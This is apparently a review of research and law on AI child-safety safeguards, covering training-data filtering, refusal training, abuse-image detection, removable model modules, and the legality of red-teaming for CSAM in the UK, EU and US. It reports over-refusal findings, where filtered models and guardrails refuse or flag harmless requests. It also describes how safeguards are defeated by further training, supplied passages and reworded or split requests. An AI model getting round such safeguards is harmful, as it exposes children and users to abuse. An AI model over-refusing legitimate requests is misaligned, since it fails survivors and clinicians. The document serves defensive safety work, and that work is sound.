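Supplying the information directly is easier. When given a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models used it well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on AI safety, warns of the same problem in models that can search the web. Such a model can be useful in explaining a difficult paper, even to a person who could find and read it with the same search tool. The filtered models were better protected with an added defence that disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects, but no combination of defences withstood both further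 training and a supplied passage.

### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues also tested two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for toxicity and other harmful content. Filtering helped much less here. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting further training designed to make it comply with harmful requests, and it was considerably more vulnerable to one type of manipulative prompt.

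They explain the contrast by distinguishing knowledge from propensity. Knowledge is precise, and a model gets it from a small number of documents. A model that wasn't trained on text identifying the mutation that let a virus spread through the air can't work it out from general familiarity with English. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as being rude or going along with whatever a user asks. It requires almost no special information, so any model that can write a polite complaint has most of what it needs to write a cruel one.

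On this account, each hypothesis is right about a different kind of material. Filtering makes a model safer when it withholds knowledge. It can't prevent a propensity, because the model can assemble the behaviour from ordinary language. It can also remove examples that would help the model recognise and avoid that behaviour.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offer it as speculation, and it rests on an uneven comparison. The biology models were four times the size of the others, different teams filtered the text in different ways, and one set of tests measured exam answers while the other measured compliance. A fair test would train two models of the same design, one without biology text and one without abusive language, using equally accurate filters, and then put the same effort into restoring what each had lost. The explanation would be wrong if the biology knowledge and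 the abusive behaviour proved equally hard to restore.

The case for withholding knowledge would also be weaker if models regularly worked out the missing facts from harmless text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether they do as an unanswered question. It also cites a 2025 finding that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. That single failure may only mean that the filter was poor, but it is a reason not to assume that withholding knowledge always works.

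### Refusing a subject the model never studied

Removing dangerous knowledge from training data might make a model worse at recognising dangerous questions, and its developer might then be unable to train it to refuse them reliably. Rathi and Radford (2026) examined this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and compared removing whole documents about medicine with blanking out only the individual medical tokens.

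Blanking out tokens weakened the ability to predict medical text far more than removing whole documents did. An unfiltered model would have needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens. For removing whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. One of the filtered models described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

The researchers then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on blanked-out text refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained without the medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The choice of filtering method may therefore matter as much as the decision to filter.

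Rathi and Radford have a good explanation for why these results seem to contradict the work on toxicity. A medical question contains terms that the filtered model has rarely seen in training, so to recognise one, the model only has to tell unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. Toxic posts mostly consist of ordinary words arranged in a hostile way, so a model that has never seen such posts has far fewer cues for recognising them.

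The same explanation predicts a weakness, which the researchers also found. Using linear probes, they could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without data on a subject can refuse the whole subject, but it will struggle to refuse only part of it.

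### Larger models

All these models are small by commercial standards. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but their largest had only 1.8 billion weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises the possibility that larger models instead need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example. If a model can learn a fact from a single document, a filter that misses one document in a hundred may not be good enough.

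As models grow larger, developers may also have a commercial reason to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that using no filter can produce the best language model, though this result concerns general performance, not safety.

Developers can use both filtering and safety training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from its training text. They also trained a separate version of the model on safety and combined what it had learned with the abilities of another version. Doing both is a sensible precaution, but a developer would also have to train an unfiltered version to find out whether filtering made the safety training easier or harder.

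### Text about women and minorities

In the experiments above, a filter is assumed to remove harmful text and little else. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models, then ran seven filters on samples of web text that each contained about 128,000 mentions of real people.

A widely used list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Of three toxicity classifiers, two removed women's names at least twice as often as men's, while the third removed about 0.1% of every group. The gap is partly because some of the women were pornographic actors, whose names often appear near words on the list. But the list ignores context, so it removes a news report about an actor's lawsuit as well as pornography.

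Quality filters were no substitute for harm filters. One discarded about 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of those the harm filters had flagged.

A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared four filters with three guardrails, which are models that check requests and answers while a chatbot is running. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. All three guardrails showed a similar bias. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. That figure probably exaggerates the error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

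Biased removal matters for detection as well as fairness. If a filter removes support groups' pages and news stories about transgender people along with abuse directed at them, the model has fewer ordinary examples to compare with the abuse. It may then treat the word "transgender" as a warning sign, refusing a teenager's innocent question while missing an insult that uses no listed word. This effect is a reasonable expectation, but the audits did not measure it because they examined filters and guardrails, not models trained on the filtered text.

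### What carries over to abuse imagery

None of these experiments involved images or material that is illegal to possess, so their findings transfer best to written requests. The results from *Safety Pretraining* suggest that lawful text about abuse, such as news reports and charities' advice, helps a model refuse. Deleting abuse images should therefore do little harm to a model's ability to refuse written requests, provided the developer doesn't also delete the lawful text by filtering with a crude word list.

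The toxicity studies don't show that keeping abuse images in a training set would help a model detect them. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the text, and the benefit of 4chan posts peaked when they made up a tenth of the training set. By contrast, LAION removed only about one link in 2.6 million. Material that rare is unlikely to have taught a model much about abuse images, so removing it is unlikely to weaken detection much.

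A developer that follows the advice to keep children and adult sexual content apart may go further and remove every sexual image it can find, a cut on the scale of the toxicity experiments. The exposure hypothesis gives good reason to expect such a model to be worse at recognising sexual images. It might still detect that an image is unlike anything in its training data, as the medical models did with medical text. But a useful detector has to tell an abuse image from a family photograph at the beach or a picture in a paediatric textbook, which resembles the finer distinction that was difficult for the medical models. Nobody has established how far the toxicity or medical results apply to images.

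The lasting inability that *Deep Ignorance* reports after filtering training data does not carry over to generating abuse images. Drawing such an image requires no rare fact, and Creţu and colleagues undid most of their own filter's protection with a little further training.

### What carries over to personal data

Personal data fits the ignorance hypothesis much better. Élise Martin's diagnosis is a specific fact that appeared in one forum post. If the developer removes the post and every copy of it, a model trained afterwards has no source for the fact, although it could still guess correctly. The removal shouldn't weaken the model's refusals either, because it can learn from many other texts what a diagnosis is and why people keep theirs private.

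A post that contains a private fact is harder to find than text about biological threats, because the fact can appear in any words, while text about biological threats tends to use a distinctive vocabulary. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the four filters looked for sexual, hateful or toxic language. A guardrail later flagged thousands of the sentences they had let through, about a third of them on privacy grounds.

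The weakness to supplied passages also matters more for personal data. The passages in the biology experiment came from scientific papers that a novice would struggle to use without help, but anyone can understand a sentence saying that a named person has multiple sclerosis. If a chatbot searches the web and finds the forum post, removing the post from its training data no longer protects her, and the chatbot has to recognise that it shouldn't repeat the post.

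## Building detection and refusal without keeping the material

A developer that has deleted prohibited material still needs to recognise it when a user uploads it or asks for it. The developer can keep lawful writing about abuse in the training set, use detection tools built by others, use written rules to teach the model to refuse, or confine risky knowledge to a part of the network that it can later remove. Of these methods, only the last may require training on the prohibited material.

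### Keeping text about abuse

A page that sexualises a child and a charity's page on how to report abuse can use many of the same words, so a keyword filter may delete both. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) instead give each web page one of three labels for each of five kinds of harm, including sexual content. A page is "topical" if it discusses the harm neutrally, as a news report or a clinical guide does, "toxic" if it promotes the harm or is an example of it, and "safe" otherwise.

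The researchers first wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 Omni, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and checked its labels against those of two human experts on 491 pages. They then used it to label enough pages to train HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier that a developer could afford to run on a web-scale collection. In the table, precision is the share of pages HarmFormer labeled toxic that were toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages it identified.

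| Kind of harm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92% | 88% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 88% | 88% |
| Illegal activities | 77% | 75% |
| Ideological harm | 64% | 57% |
| Hate and violence | 59% | 44% |

These figures somewhat overstate HarmFormer's performance, because "really toxic" here means that GPT-4 Omni called the page toxic. When checked against the human experts, GPT-4 Omni had a precision of 87% and a recall of 79% across all five harms.

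Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that only reported a harmful incident, and news reports are among the texts a developer most wants to keep. Mendu and colleagues estimated that 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl, a web archive, were toxic for sexual content and 0.5% were topical. From a million pages, a filter with HarmFormer's accuracy would remove about 19,400 of the 22,000 toxic pages and about 1,700 others. If all 1,700 were topical, the developer would lose a third of its lawful writing on the subject.

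A developer can protect some of that writing by exempting trusted sources, such as legislation, medical journals and child-protection charities. This doesn't protect a survivor's account on a personal blog, which may also contain sensitive personal data. Under the GDPR, the developer would need a legal basis for keeping such an account, and should probably remove names first.

Mendu and colleagues worked only with English pages and hadn't yet trained a model on text filtered in this way. The refusal results from *Safety Pretraining* suggest that doing so would help. But the filter preserves only text, and a model that has read a great deal about abuse may still not recognise a photograph of it.

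### Hashes as a lawful remnant

When a reviewer confirms an abuse image, the developer can compute its hashes before moving the file into the preservation store. The Technology Coalition, an industry group, describes how companies and NCMEC create hashes of confirmed images and screen uploads against them. With the hashes, the developer can delete the picture and still recognise copies of it in its next training set, in users' uploads and in its model's outputs.

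The developer may never again have more than the hash. Under section 2258C of Title 18, NCMEC may share hashes but not images, and only for the "sole and exclusive purpose" of letting a company stop online child exploitation. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, the police may not return the images either.

Some details of a picture can sometimes be recovered from its perceptual hash. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites research that did this with hashes from NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hashing system. A developer should therefore restrict access to its perceptual hashes, even though it may lawfully hold them.

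On a model's outputs, hash matching can catch a picture that the model memorised, but not a new one.

### Training a classifier on real abuse images

The obvious way to detect new abuse images is to train a classifier on confirmed ones, but few people are allowed to do this. Coelho and colleagues, citing a 2021 government document, report that the UK prohibits anyone from training models on its Child Abuse Image Database, even if the police handle the data. In Brazil, the Federal Police run researchers' software on images that the researchers never see.

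An American developer would run a serious risk by using the files in its own preservation store, because its legal protection may cover only reporting and preserving them.

Poland has a more workable arrangement. For *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut trained classifiers on images held by Dyżurnet, a public hotline for reporting illegal material. They sent their programs to the hotline's isolated server and received only overall results. They couldn't look at the illegal images, so they had to study the classifier's mistakes on public ones. An early version wrongly flagged people eating, close-ups of hands and scenes with a bed. Adding everyday photographs to the training data fixed many of these errors.

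The classifier decides whether a picture is sexually explicit, and a separate age estimator would decide whether it shows a child. Gutfeter and colleagues compared different training data on the same set of hotline images:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hotline images | 89.6% |
| Hotline images, adult pornography and everyday photographs | 90.2% |
| Adult pornography and everyday photographs only | 71.0% |

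The 71% accuracy is only about seven points higher than a program would have scored by calling every image explicit, because about 64% of the test images were explicit.

This is fairly direct evidence that lawful substitutes lack something a detector needs. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the adult dataset used a different definition of pornography and contained many near-identical video frames. The result also concerns a specialised classifier. It is a reason for a hotline to train one on abuse images, but not for anyone to leave such images in the training set of a chatbot or an image generator.

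The trained classifier needs protection too. *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) argues against publishing a model trained directly on abuse images, because an attacker may be able to recover sensitive information from its weights. Offenders could also use a public detector to search for the material.

Most developers will therefore have to get their classifier from a vendor. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse imagery, with Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API dominating the market. Vendors rarely publish error rates, and buyers typically can't find out whether a product was trained on confirmed abuse images. François and colleagues propose that bodies such as NCMEC run the classifiers on a secure set of verified images and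 return the scores in a standard format. Buyers need to know a classifier's weaknesses to compensate for them. Vendors may object that publishing these weaknesses would help offenders, but offenders can find them by trial and error.

### Combining age and nudity

A developer can also build a detector entirely from lawful data by combining two ordinary classifiers. It flags a picture if

estimated chance that it shows a child ≥ a, and estimated chance that it is sexually explicit ≥ b

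where a and b are thresholds that the developer chooses.

Suppose a developer combines the best child detector tested by Creţu and colleagues, which caught 93.9% of pictures of children but wrongly flagged 35% of other pictures, with a nudity detector that catches 90% of explicit pictures. If the two detectors make mistakes independently, together they catch 0.939 × 0.9, or about 85%, of abuse images. But they also flag 0.35 × 0.9, or about 32%, of adult pornography, which is far more common on the web than abuse imagery. The developer could raise the age threshold a to reduce these false alarms, but would then miss more teenagers.

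The published results on real abuse images are no better. The Brazilian police dataset has 2,138 pictures, of which 836 show abuse. Ernesto and colleagues report that an earlier detector based on nudity and age caught 64.6% of the abuse images, and that 68.6% of the pictures it flagged showed abuse.

Ernesto and colleagues improved on this by adding software that recognises objects, poses and types of room. Each program turns an image into a list of numbers, and a small model learns from those lists which combinations indicate abuse. On images set aside for testing, the best version detected 84% of the abuse images, and 82.9% of the images it flagged were abuse images. Only the small final model learned from abuse images, so researchers can share everything else freely.

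The dataset's balance helped the detector, because it has nearly three times as many abuse images as pictures of adult pornography, and a detector that barely considers age can do well on that mix. On the open web, such a detector would constantly flag adult pornography. On the pictures the team used to compare versions, the nudity software alone scored 90.5% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, while the age and gender software alone scored between 52% and 59%. An officer who examined the nudity software's groupings also found that it placed girls in swimwear, but not boys, near adult pornography.

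The scores imply that the combined detector flagged about one lawful picture in ten. That rate may be acceptable when an officer is sorting a suspect's hard drive, where abuse images are common and somebody will review the results anyway. In a training set of 5 billion pictures, it would mean around 500 million false alarms.

A detector that relies on age and nudity also misses abuse that shows neither clearly. In the Brazilian data, about 10% of images have no visible face, so the age software can't analyse them. François and colleagues note that such a detector also misses abuse images without explicit nudity, which a classifier trained on confirmed material is more likely to recognise.

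### Teaching refusals from written rules

A developer can train a chatbot to refuse to help make child sexual abuse images without using any such images. The developer writes a policy that prohibits sexual content about children and lists what remains allowed, such as explaining the law or helping a survivor write a statement to the police. Staff or another model then write short, non-graphic examples of prohibited and allowed requests, each with a good reply, and the developer trains the chatbot on them. The examples should describe what a user wants without writing it out in full, because some countries, including Canada, also prohibit certain written sexual material about children.

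A developer can also teach a model the reasons behind its replies. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing their "model spec", the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. They did this after pretraining and before the usual training on example conversations. Two models then trained on identical examples could still follow different values, depending on which spec their documents had discussed. The method might help a chatbot handle requests its examples don't cover, but developers would need to test it separately for a policy on child abuse.

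Mendu and colleagues give some idea of how well written rules work for detection. They tested Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model from Meta, on 1,680 sentences, about a third of them harmful. Their precision and recall figures imply the following:

| Detector | Harmful sentences caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 with its usual categories | 81% | 29% |
| Llama Guard 3 with written descriptions of the test's categories | 75% | 21% |
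| The same, plus two examples per category | 78% | 20% |
| GPT-4 Omni with the researchers' own instructions | 91% | 16% |

Better instructions help, but even GPT-4 Omni flagged about one harmless sentence in six. The sentences covered sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm in general, so the figures for child abuse could be better or worse.

A policy that works for one model may also fail on another. Using instructions that Mendu and colleagues had developed for it, GPT-4 Omni detected 79% of toxic web pages. With the same instructions, Google's Gemini 2 Flash detected 55% and the smaller Gemma 2 detected 23%. Current models probably follow such instructions better, but a developer should still retest its policy whenever it changes the model.

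False alarms matter more when screening messages to a chatbot than when filtering a training set. A survivor may describe what happened to ask whether it was a crime. A paediatrician may ask which injuries suggest abuse, and a moderator may need help sorting reports. Their messages can contain the same words as an offender's, and a chatbot that refuses them all fails people who are trying to deal with the harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that refusals and classifiers are hard to make robust without making a model worse at harmless requests.

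A good policy is therefore based on what the user wants the chatbot to do. The chatbot can discuss abuse with a survivor, without graphic detail, and still refuse to write a sexual scene for someone who claims to be a survivor. The developer could offer moderators verified accounts with different rules, since a chatbot can't reliably check what job someone has.

Written rules work least well when the wording of a request gives little sign of what the user wants. A user can upload a photograph and ask for an innocent-sounding change, or spread a prohibited request over several harmless ones. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies look for repeated attempts to reword a blocked request, slow down or restrict users who make them, and send serious cases to human reviewers. These measures also need no abuse imagery, but they only work while the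 company controls the service.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which part of a network learns from particular data, so that the developer can later remove that part.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a simple version. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the risky subject. When a training text is labelled as risky, the general weights stay as they are and only the reserved ones change:

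new reserved weights = old reserved weights − η × g(text, old weights)

The developer switches the reserved part off for some of the text labelled safe, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. The whole network trains normally on everything else, including any risky text that the labels missed. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The researchers used this method to remove biology from a small language model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed about 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge, the same as for a model trained with strict data filtering. An attacker needed only 13 million tokens to do the same to a model treated with a leading unlearning method. The model needed about 5% more computation to learn general subjects than it would have with ordinary training.

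The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missed labels. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, similar unlabelled texts mostly change that part too. To test this, Shilov and colleagues tried to confine Spanish in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on under 1 million tokens of it.

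Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their models have a separate module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, so one training run gives 16 possible combinations. A company could leave the virology module in place for a vetted laboratory and remove it for everyone else. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, a model with the modules removed predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Filtering left the figure at 85%. (Neither figure could fall to zero, because general knowledge of English helps with any subject.)

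Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights, and removal worked better as the models grew. They didn't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses this for mixture-of-experts models, which have many sub-networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. During later training, the router keeps sending text on the hazardous subject to the same experts, so most of the new hazardous knowledge goes there too. The developer removes those experts before publishing the model and keeps the full version for authorised users. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to a finished model by training removable add-ons while the original weights stay frozen, and tests this on models with up to 32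 billion weights. Anthropic, which took part in Roland and colleagues' work, hasn't used their method in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

None of this makes it lawful to train on abuse imagery. The developer would have to hold the files throughout training, and possessing them is an offence even if the module is later removed. The module might also create a new legal problem, because it would be a compact file trained mainly on abuse images. If it helped a model produce such images, a prosecutor in England could argue that somebody had made it for that purpose, and the Crime and Policing Act will prohibit making such a file.

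Training on personal data itself needs a legal basis, so a removable module doesn't make unlawful training lawful. Such a module also doesn't suit a request like Élise Martin's, because a developer can't reserve part of a network for each person who might complain.

The method looks more useful for lawful material that a developer wants for detection but not for generation. A company could train on adult pornography, confine what the model learns to one module, keep that module for its own moderation system and remove it from the public model. If hash matching had missed some abuse images, training on them might mostly change the same module, because they resemble the pornography. This is a guess based on experiments with text, and the company would still have stored the missed files.

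### Comparing the options

| Option | Legal exposure | What it detects | What it misses | Survives release of open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-aware filtering | Low, but survivors' accounts can contain sensitive personal data | Harmful text in a training set; the text it keeps helps a model refuse written requests | Images, and about one toxic sexual page in eight | Yes, though users can retrain the model on what it lacks |
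| Hashes and outside classifiers | Low for the developer; whoever trains on abuse images needs legal authority | Known images and many new ones | Heavily altered copies, hidden faces, abuse without nudity | No, they run outside the model |
| Refusals from written rules | Low, if the examples aren't graphic | Prohibited requests and repeated attempts | Innocent wording, uploaded pictures | Only until somebody trains them away |
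| Removable modules | High for abuse imagery, lower for lawful material | Nothing; they remove an ability | Abilities that the rest of the network can recombine | Yes, if the developer removes the module first |

### Choosing safeguards for an image editor

Suppose a company called Cedar runs an online image editor and also wants to publish the weights of the model behind it. Cedar has found 300 abuse images in the model's training set, reported them and moved them to a preservation store.

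Cedar keeps hashes of the 300 images, obtains larger hash lists from child-protection organisations, and checks every upload and output against them all. It replaces the crude word list it had used on its training text with a topic-aware filter that exempts legal, medical and charity websites. It also uses a written policy to train the editor's chat part to refuse prohibited requests, after asking survivors' groups and clinicians to review the examples.

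For new abuse images, Cedar has to choose between a vendor's classifier and its own combination of age and nudity detection. Cedar handles 10 million uploads a day, nearly all of them lawful. If the vendor's classifier wrongly flags one lawful picture in 1,000, Cedar gets about 10,000 false alarms a day. Four reviewers could check them at ten seconds each. A detector that flags one lawful picture in ten would produce a million false alarms a day and require about 400 reviewers.

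Cedar can measure the false alarms from the vendor's classifier itself by running it on lawful photographs. It can't lawfully collect abuse images to measure how many the classifier misses, so it has to rely on the vendor or an outside body with access to the material for that figure.

Cedar buys the classifier and uses its own age and nudity detector only on requests whose wording seems sexual. If those make up 1% of the total, the detector produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. Cedar blocks flagged requests automatically but reports them only if a reviewer finds stronger evidence.

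These safeguards cover much of what recital 12 of the EU's AI regulation lists, but most of them would not protect a published copy of the weights. Cedar could retrain the model with adult sexual content in a removable module, but nobody has shown that this works for an image generator. Experiments by Creţu and colleagues also suggest that a little further training could restore much of what removing the module took out. Cedar should therefore keep the image model on its own servers. It could instead publish the topic-aware text filter, which other developers could use and which has never processed an abuse image.

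## Testing refusals when the output would be illegal

Cedar, the imaginary image-editing company, has chosen its safeguards and now needs to know whether they work. The obvious test is legally risky because it involves asking the editor for CSAM many times, in many ways, and counting the refusals. If the editor generates even one abuse image, Cedar has made CSAM, and the employee running the test may have committed a crime.

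### When a failed test is a crime

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that in Britain a red-teamer can commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal imagery. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Developers therefore can't find out when a safeguard fails, or whether a repair has fixed it.

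American federal law is slightly more lenient because it has a defence for possessing fewer than three images, which might cover a tester whose model failed once. It wouldn't cover a serious testing programme, since a model that fails 1% of the time will produce about ten images in 1,000 requests. The defence also doesn't cover making the images.

Regulators and child-safety groups expect developers to know how well their safeguards work. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a provider's safeguards to be adequate even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, have also committed to Thorn's child-safety principles, which include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM, even though criminal law may forbid such testing.

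### The British testing defence

The UK has the most detailed plan for resolving this. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence covers testing whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it.

Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence can apply. They include making, sharing and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing an abuse-image generator, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent. Another is possessing a "paedophile manual", which is written guidance on abusing children. A text-only chatbot's answer to a test question could therefore be illegal to keep. According to Hanson, the bill originally allowed testing only for CSAM, and the government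 widened it to cover material such as advice on grooming.

The Act doesn't set out who qualifies as a tester. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Ministers can set and change conditions for each authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission. The government also promised to convene experts to design safeguards that prevent leaks, protect sensitive data and support the researchers' wellbeing. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, an authorised organisation could also keep generators that offenders have adapted, for example to study what they can do.

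Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to create the defence. As of early December 2026, ministers don't appear to have made any regulations. Testers won't have this protection until they do, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Lord Hanson told the Lords, in the debate published by Parallel Parliament, that testing would be subject to "strict mandatory operational safeguards".

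The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) gives the government's reasons for leaving so much to regulations. The conditions will probably be technical, and the list of testers may need to change quickly. Ministers also wanted a single system for the whole UK. A Scottish parliamentary committee pointed out that the two parliaments could have achieved this by passing matching laws.

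The penalties for careless testers are still unsettled. Regulations may make it a criminal offence to break the conditions, but one punishable only by a fine. That would be very lenient for a tester who copied abuse images onto an unsecured laptop. The regulations could deal with this by withdrawing the defence from anyone who seriously breaks the conditions, exposing that person to prosecution for the underlying offence.

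The Act permits testing but doesn't require it. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* notes that some campaigners wanted more, and The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* reports that child protection groups pushed for mandatory tests. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a member of Parliament asked the government in January 2026 to consider requiring tests. Requiring them before the defence exists would make little sense, because Parliament would be ordering companies to risk committing a crime.

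### National defences in the EU

The EU has left the legality of CSAM testing to its member states, because its exception for such testing depends on each country's "without right" defence. Recital 13 of the EU's 2026 regulation lists, among its examples of this defence, police investigations and red-teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban.

A recital can't create a defence that a country's criminal law lacks. Each member state therefore decides whether a private company may test for CSAM, whether it needs permission first, and whether it may store the results or only generate them. If a developer has offices in two member states and only one allows private red-teaming, its testers in that state could work lawfully, but a colleague in the other might commit an offence by opening the results on a shared server.

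The recital's wording also suits some kinds of research better than others. A developer that checks its own product before release is plainly assessing compliance, but a university that compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one is studying a method and might have to rely on a different national exception. The EU's approach has one advantage over the British plan: a company in a member state with a suitable defence can use that defence now.

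Testing for intimate images of adults is much easier, because a developer can use photographs of adult volunteers who have explicitly agreed to that use.

### The American argument over a safe harbour

The US has no federal safe harbour to protect people who do this kind of testing in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who studied Amazon's reports, argues for one in an interview with Mithani (2025), *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, so the public benefits if those companies find faults before offenders do. Red-teamers have to work "with one hand tied behind their backs" because they must obey legal limits that offenders ignore.

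Pfefferkorn's preferred solution is a short, narrow act of Congress. The alternatives she describes are weaker:

- The Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers. It adopted a similar policy for computer-security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw it.
- The president could issue an executive order, which the next president could revoke.
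- Individual companies could make private agreements with the department, but this would be impractical for a large number of developers.
- States could exempt testing from their own laws. Arkansas has done so, but a state exemption gives no protection against federal charges.

Legal uncertainty already discourages red-teaming. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his organisation would do more of it if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, his team has to wait for partners who can lawfully store and view CSAM to explain what went wrong, whereas an ordinary software team could inspect the failures and try a fix the same afternoon.

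OpenAI asked for similar protection in April 2026. It wants states to protect good-faith efforts to detect and report abuse, preserve evidence, conduct safety research and red-teaming, and develop protective technology. It also wants federal policymakers to protect red-teaming that involves images, in cooperation with the Department of Justice. The protection would not cover negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct. The exclusion for unlawful conduct needs careful drafting, because making an abuse image is unlawful unless the safe harbour permits it.

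The same document recommends that states clearly prohibit attempts to create CSAM, including attempts that a model refuses. Such a law is reasonable for offenders, but it could also cover red-teamers, who type the same requests. A tester could argue that they wanted the model to refuse and so didn't intend to create anything, but passing the safe harbour and the attempt law together would be safer. By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, so a company testing across the country has many state laws to consider besides the federal ones.

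The PROACTIV bill wouldn't fill the gap, because it concerns CSAM in datasets, not requests to a finished model.

### Objections to protecting testers

Offenders might pose as safety researchers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude a stranger who claims to be doing research at home, but also independent academics, who have less reason than a company to overlook embarrassing results. The British approach of authorising named organisations could include academics and still keep impostors out, though it would be slower.

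Testing can also harm people even when everyone is honest. Staff may have to look at disturbing pictures, and a model that memorised a real abuse photograph of a known victim could reproduce it during the test. Testers can reduce both risks by having software classify the results and delete them unopened, but somebody will still need to check a sample because the classifier makes mistakes. An American safe harbour would also need to specify whether the duties to report and preserve CSAM apply to a company's own test images. If they do, the company would have to keep the abuse images from every failed test.

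Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see protection for red-teamers as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment. This objection is strongest against a broad immunity that would protect a company after it released a dangerous product, and has little force against a rule that protects only the test. If Cedar's testers find that its editor fails one time in 50 and Cedar releases it anyway, the law should explicitly allow the testers' records to be used against Cedar.

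### What a developer can test lawfully

Cedar can still learn a good deal without any special protection by disconnecting the image model and sending written requests only to the chat part of its editor, which decides whether to pass them on. This test shows how often the chat part refuses, but not what the image model would have drawn if a request had been passed on, or how the editor handles an innocent-sounding request about an uploaded photograph. Text-only testing also carries some risk where some written material is illegal, as the British list of offences shows.

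Cedar can test more of the system by letting a request pass through every earlier check and halting the program before it starts to form a picture. An image generator typically starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Cedar's engineers would halt it before the first step, because a half-finished picture may already be recognisable. This tests how the earlier checks work together, but it doesn't show whether the image model could have drawn what the user wanted, or whether the filter on finished pictures would have caught it.

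Cedar can test the whole system if it uses a lawful subject as a stand-in for the illegal one. Researchers have already tested data filtering with a child wearing glasses as the stand-in. To test refusals, Cedar could temporarily ban a harmless subject, such as purple umbrellas, protect that ban with the same kinds of safeguard, and have testers try to get round it. The testers could examine every failure freely. The results would apply to CSAM only if the two bans were about equally hard to enforce, and they probably aren't, because an umbrella is easy to recognise but even people struggle to judge whether someone is 17 or a young-looking 19.

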